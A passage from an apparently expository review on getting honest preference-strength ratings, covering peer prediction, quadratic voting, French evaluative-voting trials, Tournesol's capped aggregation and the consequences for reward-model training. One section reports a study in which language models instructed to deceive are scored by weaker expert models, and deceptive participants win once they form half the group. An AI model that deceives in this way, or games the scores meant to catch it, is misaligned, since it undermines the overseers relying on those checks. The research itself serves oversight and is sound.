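Some groups also received payments under a version of the Bayesian truth serum for small groups. The researchers didn't explain the formula but told participants that honest people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. When people with a grant at stake answered in private, the payments roughly doubled the accuracy of their reports about others, though the estimate is imprecise. Averaged over private and public answers, the payments restored nearly all the accuracy lost when a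 grant was at stake, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The payments did not make people's reports about themselves more accurate. This is discouraging for intensity ratings, which are reports about the rater's own preferences. Larger payments might have worked better, since the grant was worth 60 times the promised bonus. Participants didn't know that a top rating would add only one ticket to the 20 they already had.

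Hussam and colleagues also compared two ways of answering. People first gave each neighbour one of five grades relative to the wider community, which let them put all their friends at the top. They then ranked the group from first to last, so raising one person meant lowering another. A ranking is in effect a strict quota, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much people distorted their grades and their rankings.

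In *Paying for the Truth* (2016), Roth and Rigol ran an experiment with farmers, whose reports about their neighbours decided who won cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, the farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Peer-based payments improved their reports, making them about as accurate as when pay depended on a later check of the facts.

### Language models as participants

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models, as a way to judge answers that a supervisor is too weak to check. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads another participant's answer and estimates again. The participant whose answer the expert read scores

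log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer),

where the second answer is the one the expert read. If reading it raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the score is 0.69. If the probability falls to 5%, the score is −0.69. Honest answers should score higher because they are more useful for predicting what others will say.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They had the correct answers but did not use them in the scoring. They instructed some participants to deceive, then used logistic regression to predict from the scores which participants were honest. A lower prediction error means more resistance to deception.

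The usual alternative is to have one model grade another's answers directly, but such judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answers it reads, and a misleading one harms its prediction more.

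The pattern has exceptions. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions in one pairing where the expert was much smaller than the participants, but also on 81% in a pairing where the expert was larger. In another pairing with a smaller expert, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%.

The scores also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters.

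This is good evidence that peer prediction can sort honest from deceptive models on questions with right answers. It is much weaker evidence about human raters, because the deceptive models were mostly following an instruction to deceive, and none had to choose between a better score and a preferred outcome. The method's performance also varied widely by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Matters of taste, where there may be no shared truth, are likely to be even harder.

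In one test with four participants, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. Results were better with a smaller expert, but an organised campaign by raters could still be a problem.

### Checking against known answers

For questions of fact, a developer can often avoid these difficulties by mixing in *gold questions*, whose answers it already knows, and paying raters according to how well they do on them. Faltings and colleagues note that when payment depends on the truth, accuracy can be the best strategy whatever anyone else reports. Raters then gain nothing by agreeing to say the same thing. The developer doesn't have to check every answer, because even a small chance of a check preserves the incentive to be honest, as Lehmann explains.

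Gold questions can't elicit honest ratings on matters of taste. If a developer decides that one poem is only "slightly better" than another and penalises raters who disagree, the raters will learn to copy the developer's taste. A rater could also answer every factual gold question correctly and exaggerate everywhere else.

A developer could adapt Weaver and Prelec's use of made-up names by showing raters two identical answers and seeing who reports a strong preference. This would expose raters who choose the ends of the scale out of habit or carelessness, but it would miss strategic raters, who exaggerate real preferences and have none between identical answers.

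### Payments against a stake

The experiments differ in what participants knew, how much work honesty took and whether they cared about the result.

| Test | What participants knew about the payments | Did honesty take effort? | Reason to want a particular result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The full table; they had to pass a quiz | No | None |
| Weaver and Prelec | Usually only that honesty paid | Little | None, though some earned money for each claim |
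| John, Loewenstein and Prelec | That honesty paid, with a link to the theory | Little | None, but honesty could be embarrassing |
| Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (marbles) | Everything | Yes | None |
| Karger and colleagues | The general idea | Yes | None |
| Hussam and colleagues | Only that honesty paid | Little | A $100 grant for themselves or a friend |

In most of the successful experiments, peer prediction got people to work harder or to admit something awkward. The Indian experiments show that modest payments can also counter favouritism, but participants in those experiments reported facts that neighbours knew about each other. Raters in a dataset are strangers, and may know nothing about how much an answer matters to another rater.

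Hussam and colleagues compared payments with no payments while the stake stayed the same, but none of these experiments compared small payments with large ones. So they can't test the theoretical prediction that exaggeration keeps shrinking as payments rise. None of them used peer prediction to pay people for saying how strongly they preferred one option when their answers also decided which option they got.

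## Experiments that test budgets

Researchers can test a budget of credits in an ordinary opinion survey, because it involves neither money nor other people's answers. They ask about several political issues, give some participants credits to spend on those issues, and check which group's answers best predict how people act.

### Credits and agreement scales

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, surveyed 3,551 Americans from a panel designed to represent the country. They asked about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage, and randomly gave each participant one of three sets of questions:

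- An agreement scale (also called a Likert scale) with seven steps, from strong opposition to strong support.
- The same scale, followed by a five-point question about how important the issue was to the participant personally. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- Quadratic voting, with 100 credits to buy votes for or against the ten policies.

Participants then had several chances to act on their opinions. They learned that they had entered a lottery for $100, and decided how much of the prize they would give to one of four campaign groups, which were for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them did two more tasks. They could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers measured how much they wrote. They also decided how much of a prize to share with a stranger, and could change the amount after hearing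 that this person had donated in favour of immigration and against gun control. (The researchers later realised that tax rules barred them from paying the donations, but participants didn't know this when they chose.)

For each task, Cavaillé and colleagues estimated the gap in behaviour between people at the two ends of each scale. All three methods detected real differences, and even on the plain agreement scale, people with strong opinions about gun control donated more than people with mild ones. But credits separated people more sharply. For donations to the gun groups, the gap was 0.59 standard deviations larger with credits than with the plain scale. On all four measures from the later tasks, the gap with credits was at least twice the gap with the plain scale. The importance question widened the gap by at most half on those measures, and none of its improvements over the plain scale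 was statistically significant.

It is less certain that credits are better than the importance question. The estimates favour credits, but fewer people did the later tasks, and the difference on those tasks could be due to chance.

Credits helped mainly by separating people who crowd together at the end of an agreement scale. Most participants strongly supported gun control on that scale, some perhaps because their party expected it. Participants with credits had to choose between issues, and those who spent fewer votes on gun control also donated less. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the agreement scale, but among participants with credits, the share who were women rose steadily with the number of votes they gave it.

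The gap probably exaggerates the advantage, though. Few people cast more than seven votes on anything, so answers at the top of the credit scale are rarer than "strongly favour". Moving every answer on the agreement scale halfway towards the middle would double the estimated gap without adding any information. Cavaillé and colleagues say that the noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

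A more basic limit is that the survey decided nothing, so participants had little reason to lie. The donations show that credits are informative under those conditions, but not that people would stay truthful if their votes decided gun policy and moving credits to a close question could change the result.

### From piles at the ends to a peak

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) examined how credits change the overall pattern of answers. The study surveyed 3,198 registered American voters about ten proposals. One group used a seven-point agreement scale, another used a budget of 100 credits, and a third used both.

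Many answers piled up at one or both ends of the agreement scale, but with credits they formed something closer to a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, is 0 for a bell curve and about −1.2 when answers spread evenly over the scale. For a ban on abortion, it rose from −1.13 on the agreement scale to −0.17 with credits. Answers also became less lopsided on almost every proposal.

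Much of this change follows from the arithmetic of the budget. Someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten proposals can cast only about three votes on each, on a scale that goes up to ten. This forces answers closer to the middle whatever people think, so a peaked distribution is not evidence that they have become more moderate or more honest.

Quarfoot and colleagues provide better evidence by asking participants which issues they wanted more information about, so that they could take action. Of those who chose the strongest support for a proposal on the agreement scale, 42.3% asked for information about it. Of those who cast three or more votes for it, 42.8% did, so at this level the two methods were equally informative. But the number of votes also revealed differences within the second group, as people who cast four or more were more likely to ask than people who cast three.

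Credits also revealed the priorities of people who seemed to care about everything. Among participants who used both methods, 13% gave one of the two most extreme answers to at least eight of the ten proposals on the agreement scale, but only 7% cast three or more votes on that many. One participant felt strongly about every issue except the fight against ISIS but, with credits, voted only on the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay. Similarly, a developer can't tell which preferences matter most to a rater who marks every one as "much better", and a budget would show which ones the rater gives up first.

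But budgets can also make people seem to have preferences they don't. Surprisingly few participants cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people spent a few leftover credits on issues they felt neutral about. In a training project, such votes would teach the reward model small preferences that the raters don't have.

### Scarcity and the price of votes

A budget might improve answers simply by making people compare the issues, in which case a quadratic price would be unnecessary. *I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the Crowd Dynamics Lab at the University of Illinois, studied this question in two experiments. People gave their opinions on social causes or on what matters when watching a video, some using an agreement scale and others buying votes with credits.

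All participants then entered a lottery for $35 and said how much of the prize they would give to each cause, or to each aspect of the video. Votes bought with credits matched these amounts significantly better than answers on the agreement scale did. Medium and large budgets worked better than small ones, perhaps because a small budget leaves too little room to show differences between preferences.

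A third experiment tested the budget and the price separately. Answers didn't match the donations significantly better than the agreement scale did, either with a budget and a fixed price per vote or with a quadratic price and no budget. The lab concludes that both the budget and the quadratic price are necessary. This fits the theory, since a fixed price encourages people to put everything on one issue, and prices hardly matter to someone with unlimited credits. But the lab calls these results preliminary, and failing to beat the agreement scale doesn't prove that either version is worse than the full method.

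### When votes decide the result

Laboratory elections can test honesty more directly because the experimenters assign the preferences and pay participants for getting their way, as in the experiments on averages and medians.

Columbia University's *Storable votes* describes an experiment in which participants cast more votes when they cared more, though not the exact numbers that theory recommends. The groups still did almost as well as theory predicts, so one worry about storable votes, that people can't calculate the best strategy, mattered little in this experiment.

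Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied groups with a permanent minority, which would lose every ordinary vote. Such a minority can win occasionally by saving votes for the decisions it cares about most, but only when its preference is strong and the majority's is weak. In the experiments, minorities won about as often as theory predicted, and total earnings also matched the predictions.

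These experiments are the closest tests of whether people with a stake use a budget to show what matters to them, and the participants mostly did. But they received their preferences as numbers, whereas a rater has to work out how much better one answer is before deciding how many votes to give it.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both methods on real political preferences. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them.

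About half then received one bonus vote to add to a proposition of their choice. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or a single vote with a weight of 2. For each proposition that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting it.

In both groups, every proposition had the same result as under majority voting. To estimate how often the results might differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group. They measured total benefit by the points on the winning side and compared it with the benefit from a coin toss. The table averages results over four assumptions about how people vote.

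| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved by majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share achieved by the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority win in which total benefit fell | 11% | 31% |

Both methods gave higher average benefits than majority voting, but the differences were not statistically significant. The figures in the last row rise to 28% and 36% if the simulations use participants' actual choices. The measure of benefits is also uncertain, because participants had no financial incentive to divide their 100 points truthfully.

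Immigration was the only proposition on which majority voting chose the side with fewer points, and it did so only in the bonus-vote group. Supporters were narrowly outnumbered but gave the proposition more points in total. Bonus votes should correct this kind of result, but they didn't here, partly because opponents used theirs on weaker preferences. Opponents who spent the bonus vote on immigration had given it an average of 44 points, compared with 56 among supporters who did the same. This could be exaggeration, but Casella and Sanchez say it may be pure chance.

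Casella and Sanchez found little sign that people moved votes to close contests. The immigration proposition was by far the closest, with 125 people for and 129 against in the bonus-vote group. An earlier version of the study, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), estimated that 63% of participants gave the bonus vote to their highest priority and only 4% (possibly anywhere from 0 to 14%) chose the closest contest because it was close. The rest chose a familiar topic or seemed to choose at random. At the end of the survey, participants saw an earlier poll and could change their answers, but very few did.

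This was a mild test, however. Participants gave immigration more points than any other issue, so many had an honest reason to spend their vote there. They also had little to gain from voting strategically, since one person among 300 was unlikely to decide where $250 went.

People in the quadratic group more often departed from theory by concentrating their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heaviest vote, although only 24% should have, based on the points they assigned. Suppose someone divides the points 40, 30, 20 and 10, and every unit of weight is equally likely to matter. Three votes with a weight of 1.2 each are worth 1.2 × (40 + 30 + 20) = 108, while a single vote with a weight of 2 is worth only 2 × 40 = 80. The single vote can be best only if the first priority matters more than three times as much as the second. So a budget doesn't stop people from overstating their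 favourite cause, even when they lose influence elsewhere by doing so.

### Legislatures and local government

Some public bodies have used quadratic voting for much longer lists. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Colorado House, which considered 107 bills in 2019, and a Taiwanese government technology competition with 136 proposals that year. These cases show that officials can run such votes, but not whether people voted truthfully, because nobody knows the voters' real priorities.

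According to Gitcoin, a funding platform that promotes quadratic voting, Colorado's House Democrats used an anonymous ballot to prioritise spending bills. In January 2024 a court found that anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open-meetings laws. Secrecy is the proposed defence against vote trading, so a public body may have to choose between preventing it and letting citizens see how their representatives voted.

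In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested whether quadratic surveys help politicians follow public opinion. They gave Brisbane city councillors summaries of residents' views on ten issues, collected either with credits or on an agreement scale. Councillors tended to vote for what residents supported, and the relationship was about equally strong with both methods (a slope of 0.74 with credits and 0.71 without). But the pilot had fewer than 30 councillors, and party leaders may have influenced their votes, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

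Ordinary voters may also misunderstand the method. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in Harlem, where residents voted on spending proposals. The organisation advocates quadratic voting but concluded that voters needed more education and a better interface. It also warned that results might not represent the voters until everyone understood the procedure.

### Time and effort

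In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, credits made people work harder:

| | Agreement scale | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer ten questions | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Proposals that people revised | 8% | 35% |
| Completion rate | 68% | 65% |
| Rating of the experience out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Participants who used credits also watched a 90-second video, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they really felt. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, answering with credits took about as long as answering the agreement and importance questions together, not counting the time spent on a similar video. But 6% of people with credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the others.

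In a survey for *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred dividing a budget of points among projects to ranking the projects. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) found in an experiment that dividing points was fairly easy but slower than most alternatives. Participants felt that approving a set number of projects expressed their preferences better, even though it records less detail.

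To find out why credits are demanding, Cheng and colleagues asked 40 people in a laboratory to spend credits on 6 or 24 social causes and then interviewed them. Nearly all said that working out their preferences took mental effort, and 30 found it demanding to decide exactly how many votes to give. One participant said they would probably have given one cause many more votes if it had appeared first. Having 24 causes did not clearly increase the reported workload, but each group had only ten people, so the experiment could not rule out a sizeable effect.

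Half the participants used an interface that had them sort the causes into positive, neutral and negative groups before spending their credits. In the interviews, 3 of these 20 described settling for answers that were good enough, compared with 11 of the 20 who used an ordinary list.

None of these experiments used chatbot answers, which take longer to read and are harder to remember than a one-line policy. Quarfoot and colleagues' participants spent about three extra seconds per question, which would add 50 minutes to 1,000 ratings. Rereading could add much more time. If raters revised 35% of their ratings, they would return to about nine pairs in a batch of 25 and might have to read both answers again. Sorting the pairs during the first reading might reduce rereading, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who sorted first spent more time on each option.

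## Evidence from elections, annotation data and deployed platforms

Researchers in Milan assigned each student a favourite number, so they knew what an honest vote would be. Real voters, chatbot raters and users of video platforms give their ratings in more natural conditions than a laboratory, but nobody knows what their honest ratings would be, so researchers have to infer exaggeration from the pattern of the ratings.

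### Grades on polling day

During the first round of the 2012 and 2017 French presidential elections, researchers held a second, anonymous vote in a few polling stations, which had no effect on the election. People who had just cast their official ballot could vote again under *evaluative voting*, another name for range voting.

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) report the 2017 test in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Normandy, 661 people took part, 56% of those who had voted there. Each received a ballot with grades from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5, assigned at random. According to Nuñez and Laslier's theorem, strategic voters in a large election should give only the lowest and highest grades, but few people did.

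| | Grades 0 to 3 | Grades 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with only the lowest and highest grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| The same, counting only the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairer test of strategy, because a grade for a candidate who can't win has no effect on the result. The third row shows that about a third of the voters with the longer scale gave nobody a 5. A voter who gives their favourite a 3 and their least-liked candidate a 0 uses only three-fifths of their possible influence on the gap between the two. Baujard and colleagues suggest that these voters were judging the candidates, much as a teacher grades students, and would not give top marks to a candidate who didn't deserve them.

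A voter who thinks a candidate deserves nearly full marks can say so on a six-grade scale but may have to round up on a four-grade one, so the lower figures for the longer scale don't show that it made people more honest.

Voters were also much more willing to use the bottom of the scale than the top. Participants marked each candidate as approved or not on the same ballot. Of those who approved of Emmanuel Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale and 73% on the longer one. Of those who did not approve of Marine Le Pen, only 7% gave her a middle grade on either scale. The main candidates' average scores barely changed with the length of the scale, but some little-known candidates did better on the longer one.

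A very long scale added little. In 2012, voters in Strasbourg graded candidates from 0 to 20, the scale used in French schools. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that two-thirds of the grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and only 3% were 20. Sorted into three equal bands, the grades had almost the same overall distribution as those given on a scale from 0 to 2 in another city. But about 9% of the long-scale ballots contradicted the same voter's approval votes, compared with under 4% of the three-grade ballots.

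The numbers printed on the scale mattered more than its length. In Strasbourg in 2017, some voters graded candidates from 0 to 2 and others from −1 to 1. The average grade of Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, was 0.14 above the bottom of the first scale and 0.37 above the bottom of the second. Le Pen's was 0.15 and 0.18 above, a difference that could be due to chance. Many voters were apparently willing to give a candidate they didn't know 0 but not −1, although each was the lowest grade available. Blank answers can't explain this, because they counted as the lowest grade on both scales. So a developer who asks raters to score answers from −2 to 2 may get different results from one who uses 0 to 4, even after adjusting for the different starting points.

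The ballots decided nothing, so they are better evidence of how people use a scale by habit than of how they would use it to win. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it. The French voters also graded the candidates only once, without the feedback that led the students in Milan to exaggerate more.

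Exaggerating is more rewarding when most other people don't do it. Suppose 80 raters prefer one answer and honestly report a strength of 3, while 25 prefer the other and report 10 however strongly they feel. The 25 win by 250 to 240. Baujard and colleagues similarly object that long scales give more weight to people who are willing to use the ends.

### Other reasons for extreme ratings

Even if honest voters often avoid the ends of a scale, a dataset can contain many extreme ratings for several reasons other than exaggeration. The simplest is that people really do disagree. In 2012, on a scale from 0 to 2, 60% of voters gave Le Pen the lowest grade, 13% the middle grade and 27% the highest. The corresponding figures for François Bayrou, a centrist, were 35%, 39% and 26%. The same people graded both candidates, so a general policy of using only the ends can't explain Le Pen's figures. An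 answer about abortion could divide honest raters in the same way.

Some people also use stronger grades than others for the same opinion, which is called *response style*. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes two users of the video-rating platform of that name who had rated similar videos. One kept close to the middle of the slider, and the other often went near the ends. The paper attributes the gap between their scores to rating style rather than different judgments. That is plausible, but the second user could have produced the same ratings by exaggerating.

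Self-selection can concentrate ratings at the ends of a scale even if every rating is honest. Suppose 1,000 users' opinions are spread evenly over five grades, with 200 users at each. If 20% of the users at the two ends leave a rating but only 5% of the others do, the platform receives 80 extreme ratings and 30 moderate ones. Extreme ratings then make up 73% of the total, although only 40% of users hold extreme opinions.

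The French tests show that volunteers can differ from other voters even when taking part only means filling in a second ballot at the polling station. In 2012, 54% of voters at the chosen stations took part. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports that 41% of participants who revealed their official vote had chosen François Hollande, compared with 33% of all voters at those stations. Website users choose what to rate as well as whether to rate, so strong feelings can affect the data more.

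### Ratings without a settled opinion

A rater may also have no stable preference that they could exaggerate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100.

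In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, ratings of reworded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Anyone who saw only one of these ratings might take it for a strong opinion or a deliberate exaggeration.

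Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the request and answer were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, emphasising different considerations each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive. Since the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show how common each problem is in the whole dataset.

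In PluriHarms, raters who were less consistent than the median rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so inconsistent ratings did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

Removing inconsistent raters could give exaggerators more influence, because a rater who exaggerates steadily would pass the filter. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, which could account for part of the 13-point difference.

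### Telling the causes apart

The causes have different effects if the developer changes the conditions of the task:

| Cause of the extreme ratings | The rater sees the same item again | The ratings stop having any influence | The developer assigns items instead of letting raters choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration | Still extreme | Milder | Still extreme |
| Strong opinion or response style | Still extreme | Still extreme | Still extreme |
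| Self-selection | Still extreme | Still extreme | Fewer extreme ratings overall |
| No settled opinion | Often different | Often different | Often different |

The third column is the most useful. A developer could have the same raters judge two random batches of answers and tell them truthfully which one will be used to train a model. If raters exaggerate strategically, their ratings should be stronger in the batch that counts, especially where their preferences are mild. Half the raters should start with the batch that doesn't count, because habits from the first batch could carry over to the second, as they did in Treiman and colleagues' experiments, and hide the difference.

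None of the French ballots had any influence, so they provide only half of this comparison. The other half could come from a platform whose ratings do have influence.

### Tournesol

Tournesol, a platform run by an association in Switzerland, asks the public to compare YouTube videos. Users pick two videos and move a slider between −10 and 10 to show which should be recommended more widely, and by how much. The platform uses the resulting scores for its recommendations, so the intensities users report affect what other people see. This gives users some of the same incentives as raters with a stake in a chatbot.

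Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons in 2021 partly because they worried that people who scored one video at a time would abuse the extreme values. But a comparison slider also has extreme values, so the method that converts its positions into scores still matters. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Tournesol has used since September 2023.

The first step gives each account a trust score from 0 to 1. Users get full trust if they have an email address from an organisation where it is hard to create many fake accounts, such as the World Health Organization. Others can gain trust when existing users vouch for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on 0.13, and one who vouches for five people passes on 0.08 to each. One user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole network, even if the new accounts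 vouch for others.

Trust then determines each user's voting right on a video. Tournesol also gives untrusted users some voting rights, but limits the extra voting rights on each video to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who rated it. If 20 fully trusted users and 100 untrusted ones publicly rate a video, the limit is 4 and each untrusted user gets 0.04. Another thousand untrusted accounts would make each share smaller without raising the total. Private ratings count half as much because outsiders can't check them.

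Next, the method converts each user's comparisons into scores for the videos they rated. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for slider positions, and the ends of the slider have a large effect. If a user has made only one comparison, a position of 5 puts the two videos 1.7 points apart, while a position of 10 puts them 10 points apart. The method also estimates how uncertain each score is and gives uncertain scores less influence on the final result.

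The fourth step puts all users' scores on a common scale, using up to 100 of the most active trusted users as the reference. If a user's scores put two videos 6 points apart and a reference user's scores put them 3 points apart, this suggests halving the first user's scores. The method combines many such comparisons so that a few odd ones don't dominate.

Rescaling can correct for a user who stretches every difference equally, whether from habit or on purpose, but not for one who exaggerates about a few favourite videos and is moderate about the rest. Many of the rescaled scores on Tournesol were more than 30 standard deviations from the average. Exaggeration may have contributed, and so may the earlier steps, which amplify ordinary ratings at the ends of the slider.

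Finally, the method combines the users' scores for each video. In the simplest version, the result is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of wᵤ × |z − xᵤ| over all users,

where xᵤ is a user's score for the video and wᵤ is that user's voting right. It is as if each user pulls the result towards their own score with a force equal to their voting right, while a spring pulls it back towards zero. A user whose score is far away pulls no harder than one whose score is close. The number L sets how weak the spring is, and Tournesol uses 0.1. If a fully trusted user is the only person to rate a video, they can raise it to 0.1 but no higher, whether their own score for it is 1 or 1,000. Ten such users who agree could raise it to 1.

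When many people rate a video, the spring has little effect and this version gives roughly the median. Tournesol instead aims for the 20th percentile, to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good. If users with 70% of the voting rights give a video 2 and the rest give it −2, the median is 2 but the 20th percentile is −2. This protects a sizeable minority that objects strongly, but not someone who objects alone, such as the subject of the gossip in the earlier example.

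### A cap on influence

The spring gives Tournesol a property that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call *Lipschitz resilience*, after a mathematical term for functions that can change only at a limited rate. A rule has this property if removing any one rater changes every score by at most L:

|score with the rater − score without the rater| ≤ L,

whatever that rater and the others report. It follows that F dishonest raters can shift a score by at most F × L. With unequal voting rights, the limit is L times the total voting rights of the people involved.

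Hoang and colleagues prove this guarantee for the final step of Tournesol's method, taking the rescaled scores as given. On the scale visitors see, which runs from −100 to 100, one fully trusted user can move a video with a score of 0 by at most about 10 points in this step. If no trusted user has rated the video, any number of untrusted accounts can together move it by at most about 20 points.

Neither the average nor the median caps one rater's influence in this way. If a video has only one rater, both equal that person's score. The median can also jump when there are many raters. If 50 people give a video 0 and 50 give it 10, one more rater can make the median either 0 or 10.

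Such a cap is useful on Tournesol because most videos have few ratings. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11. In 2021, a small number of users supplied most of the ratings.

The cap also limits the influence of honest raters. Allouah and colleagues prove that their method, from which Tournesol adapted several steps, recovers an opinion that all raters share if enough of them rate each option. Halving L doubles the number of raters that their proof requires. The cap would be a serious limit in a project like HelpSteer3, which has three to five raters per pair. With L at 0.1, five raters who agreed completely could move an answer's score by only 0.5.

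Simulations show the same trade-off. In Allouah and colleagues' tests with 150 honest voters, a cap of 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when there were no attackers and improved it when there were. Hoang and colleagues likewise found that a tighter cap helped when many users were untrustworthy, while a looser one was more accurate when most could be trusted. But the attackers in these tests followed fixed instructions, such as scoring videos the opposite way to everyone else, whereas real people could adapt to the rule.

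### Why a cap does not make people honest

Lipschitz resilience limits how far one rater can move the result, but it doesn't remove the reason to exaggerate. Any bounded scale already limits each report, yet raters can still gain by giving the most extreme rating. The median, by contrast, can be strategyproof, but a single rater may be able to move it a long way.

In its simplest version, with equal voting rights, Tournesol's final step has both strengths. It gives the same result as one of Moulin's rules, which takes the median of the users' scores and a set of fixed numbers. So a user who wants the result as close as possible to their own score can't gain by misstating that score.

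There is no such guarantee for the method as a whole. A user may want to push a favourite video above its rivals rather than score it accurately. Each slider position also affects the scores of two videos and how the method rescales all of that user's other scores. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues described an earlier version as approximately strategyproof, but acknowledged that the supporting theorem did not quite apply to Tournesol. Allouah and colleagues leave the question to future research.

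A developer who adopted this method could promise that no single person will have much effect on the model, but not that the ratings are truthful. That may be enough to protect the model from one hostile rater. The method is less useful for learning how strongly people feel, because its final step is designed to discard most of the difference between a strong rating and a very strong one.

### Coordinated raters

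Limiting each person's influence doesn't stop a large group of real people from shifting a score together. If an online campaign recruits 80 users with trusted email addresses, the guarantee allows them to move a video's score by up to 8, enough to take it from 0 almost to either end of the displayed scale. The platform can't easily tell such a campaign from 80 people who independently like or dislike the video.

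Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started in 2021, faces this problem on a much more prominent platform. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users' ratings determine which notes appear. Hoang and colleagues admire the system's openness but mention two weaknesses. One study found that notes appeared too slowly to reduce engagement with misinformation. In 2023, *Wired* reported insiders' claims that groups spreading disinformation had infiltrated the system and were coordinating their ratings.

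Tournesol's use of the 20th percentile and some Community Notes rules both favour broad agreement over strong support from one side. This makes it harder for an organised group to promote something, but can make it easier for the group to block it. When a Tournesol video has many raters, users with slightly more than a fifth of the voting rights can hold its score down, while raising it takes about four-fifths.

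On Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, people vote only for the better answer, so nobody can exaggerate the strength of a single vote. Supporters of one model could gain influence only by casting more votes, and they would first have to recognise its unlabelled answers. A leaderboard like this therefore needs less rescaling of ratings than Tournesol does, but it needs just as much checking of which accounts belong to different people.

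## What intensity adds and what truthful rules cost: training runs and simulations

Tournesol gives up some information about intensity to protect against hostile users. Whether a chatbot developer should make a similar trade depends on how much honest intensity ratings improve a model and how much is lost when a rule ignores them. Researchers have estimated both in separate experiments.

### Why choices alone can't identify the best model

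To prove that choices alone can't always identify the best model, Whitfill and Slocum use two models that differ on two requests. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the poem and prefers the second. When they compare the answers to one request at a time, both developers make the same choices. Any method that uses only those choices must give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the two developers would agree on every one.

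In theory, if the developer knows the dollar value of each improvement on every request, training a reward model to match those values leads to the best model. This assumes that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers and that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

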